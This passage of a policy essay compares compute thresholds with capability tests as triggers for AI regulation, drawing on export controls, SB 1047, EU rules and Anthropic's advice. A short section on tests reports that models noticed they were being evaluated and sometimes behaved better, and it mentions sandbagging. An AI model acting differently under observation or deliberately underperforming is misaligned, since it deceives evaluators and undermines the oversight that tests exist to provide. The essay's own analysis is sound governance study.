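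The number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028 about 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations and about 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators could therefore have to supervise more models and still miss some of the dangerous ones.

Distillation adds to the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that it lets a developer use an existing model to build one of similar ability with far less compute. The EU counts the operations a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but a company that buys answers from another company's model may know nothing about the compute used to produce them.

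Developers and users can also use more compute when they run a finished model, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as capable as models above it, although an older model may not be able to use 100,000 times as much compute. If a legal threshold included this compute, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found none that imposes a duty based on compute used after training.

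Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, the obvious fix, would still miss DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic has recommended that threshold for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. David Sacks objected on 30 November that it could burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. He put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's statement four days later suggests that his estimate is too high for many leading models.

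### What goes wrong with tests

Tests avoid these problems because they look at the model itself, however its developer made it. But the score depends on how hard the testers try. Take a model with a 5 per cent chance of completing any test task on a single attempt. If testers allow one attempt per task, it completes about 5 per cent of the tasks. If they allow 14 independent attempts and count a task as complete when any of them works, it completes

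1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51 per cent.

The invented rule in the opening section delayed the release of any model that completed more than half of its test tasks. Under that rule, this model could be released if testers allowed it one attempt per task, but not if they allowed it 14. Better tools, clearer instructions and fine-tuning can also raise a model's score. A legal test would therefore have to specify the testers' effort as well as the pass mark, and an attacker with a larger budget could still get more out of the model than the testers did.

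Heim and Koessler add that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. Models may also recognise a test. In 2025 and 2026, testers at several organisations found models writing in their reasoning, before they answered, that they were probably being evaluated. Some behaved better when they did, so a good result may reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary use. Researchers also worry about sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it could.

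Test results also come late. A developer can test unfinished versions of a model during training, but it must decide how to protect the run before it has any results. Thorough studies take even longer, and Anthropic had released newer models by the time its large trial proved inconclusive.

A company that benefits from not finding a dangerous ability can also choose easy tests or stop testing early. Koessler and colleagues see a similar trade-off with risk thresholds. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that a high risk was acceptable, but gives it a stronger reason to produce a low risk estimate.

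Compute thresholds can help with this by requiring every developer above a certain size to run tests, including those that would prefer not to. This is a practical reason to combine thresholds with capability evaluations, whoever drafts the rule.

### What each explanation predicts

If tradition explains the form of a trigger, the form would depend on who drafts the rule. Export-control and safety officials would choose quantities, and AI safety researchers would choose tests, even for duties that start at the same point. If measurement explains it, the form would depend on when the duty starts, and the same people would use compute before training and tests once a model exists.

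| Who wrote or backed it, and when the duty starts | Tradition predicts | Measurement predicts | What they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, notice before training (2024) | Quantity | Quantity | Compute |
| Commerce Department, export of finished weights (2025) | Quantity | Test | Compute |
| AI safety groups, exemption that developers could claim before training (2024) | Test | Quantity | A finding about capability, which legislators later removed |
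| US security agencies, access before release (2026) | Quantity | Test | Test |
| Anthropic, advice on which models the law should cover (2026) | Test | Quantity | Compute |

Commerce's proposed notice before training doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because both predict a compute threshold. The chemical laws that select sites by tonnage also fit both, since inspectors needed some way to find the sites before they could assess them. The tests that AI safety researchers proposed for deciding whether to release a model fit both as well. These cases make up much of the apparent support for the historical claim, but they would look the same if professional background had no influence.

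Anthropic's advice is more informative. The company published the first frontier safety policy, and McCandlish argues that regulators should consider what models can do as well as how much compute developers use. Yet Anthropic recommends a compute threshold to decide which models the law should cover. Its 2023 policy made a similar division.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed limits that would apply between those two points. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, which a developer would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, though he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers can read the loss during a run, so it suits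 a limit that might apply halfway through. But it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code, among other things. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

The early version of California's SB 1047 partly fits both explanations. AI safety groups backed its capability-based exemption, as the tradition explanation predicts, and legislators removed the exemption partly because of the timing problem, as the measurement explanation predicts. Industry pressure contributed to the bill's other changes, so measurement doesn't fully explain its final form.

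The best evidence for tradition is the January 2025 control on exports of model weights. An exporter has a finished model and could test it, yet the Commerce Department used a threshold of 10^26 training operations. A supporter of the measurement explanation can reply that no official test existed at the time. Computer exports are also hard for that explanation, since officials preferred a rating even for machines that were ready to run. The explanation therefore has to consider a measure's cost and how easily others can check it, as well as when it can be taken. That makes it more realistic but also harder to refute, since almost any choice of compute can be called convenient.

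The explanation from tradition can also be adjusted to fit apparent counterexamples. When the security agencies chose a test in 2026, they had been working with AI safety researchers for years, so one can argue that they had absorbed the researchers' tradition. They had also graded computers by evaluation in the 1980s. If their own history explains the choice, tradition did matter, but the historical claim was about the wrong traditions. China's rules are a clearer case of professional habit. Measurement might explain why internet regulators tested finished chatbots, but not why a service's power to influence the public triggered the rules, or why so many of the test questions were about politics.

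Upcoming decisions could give better evidence about which explanation is right. The Commerce Department might write a new control on exports of finished models, now that the NSA has a test of cyber abilities. If the department used compute again despite having a test that it trusted and exporters could use, that would be strong evidence for tradition. California's Department of Technology will start recommending updates to the state's definitions in January 2027, and the European Commission can add benchmarks to the AI Act. If the measurement explanation is right, both will keep a figure that developers can calculate before training, and use tests only to add models that already exist. If either one dropped compute and tied duties that start before training to a test score, the measurement explanation would be wrong about the case it should explain most easily.
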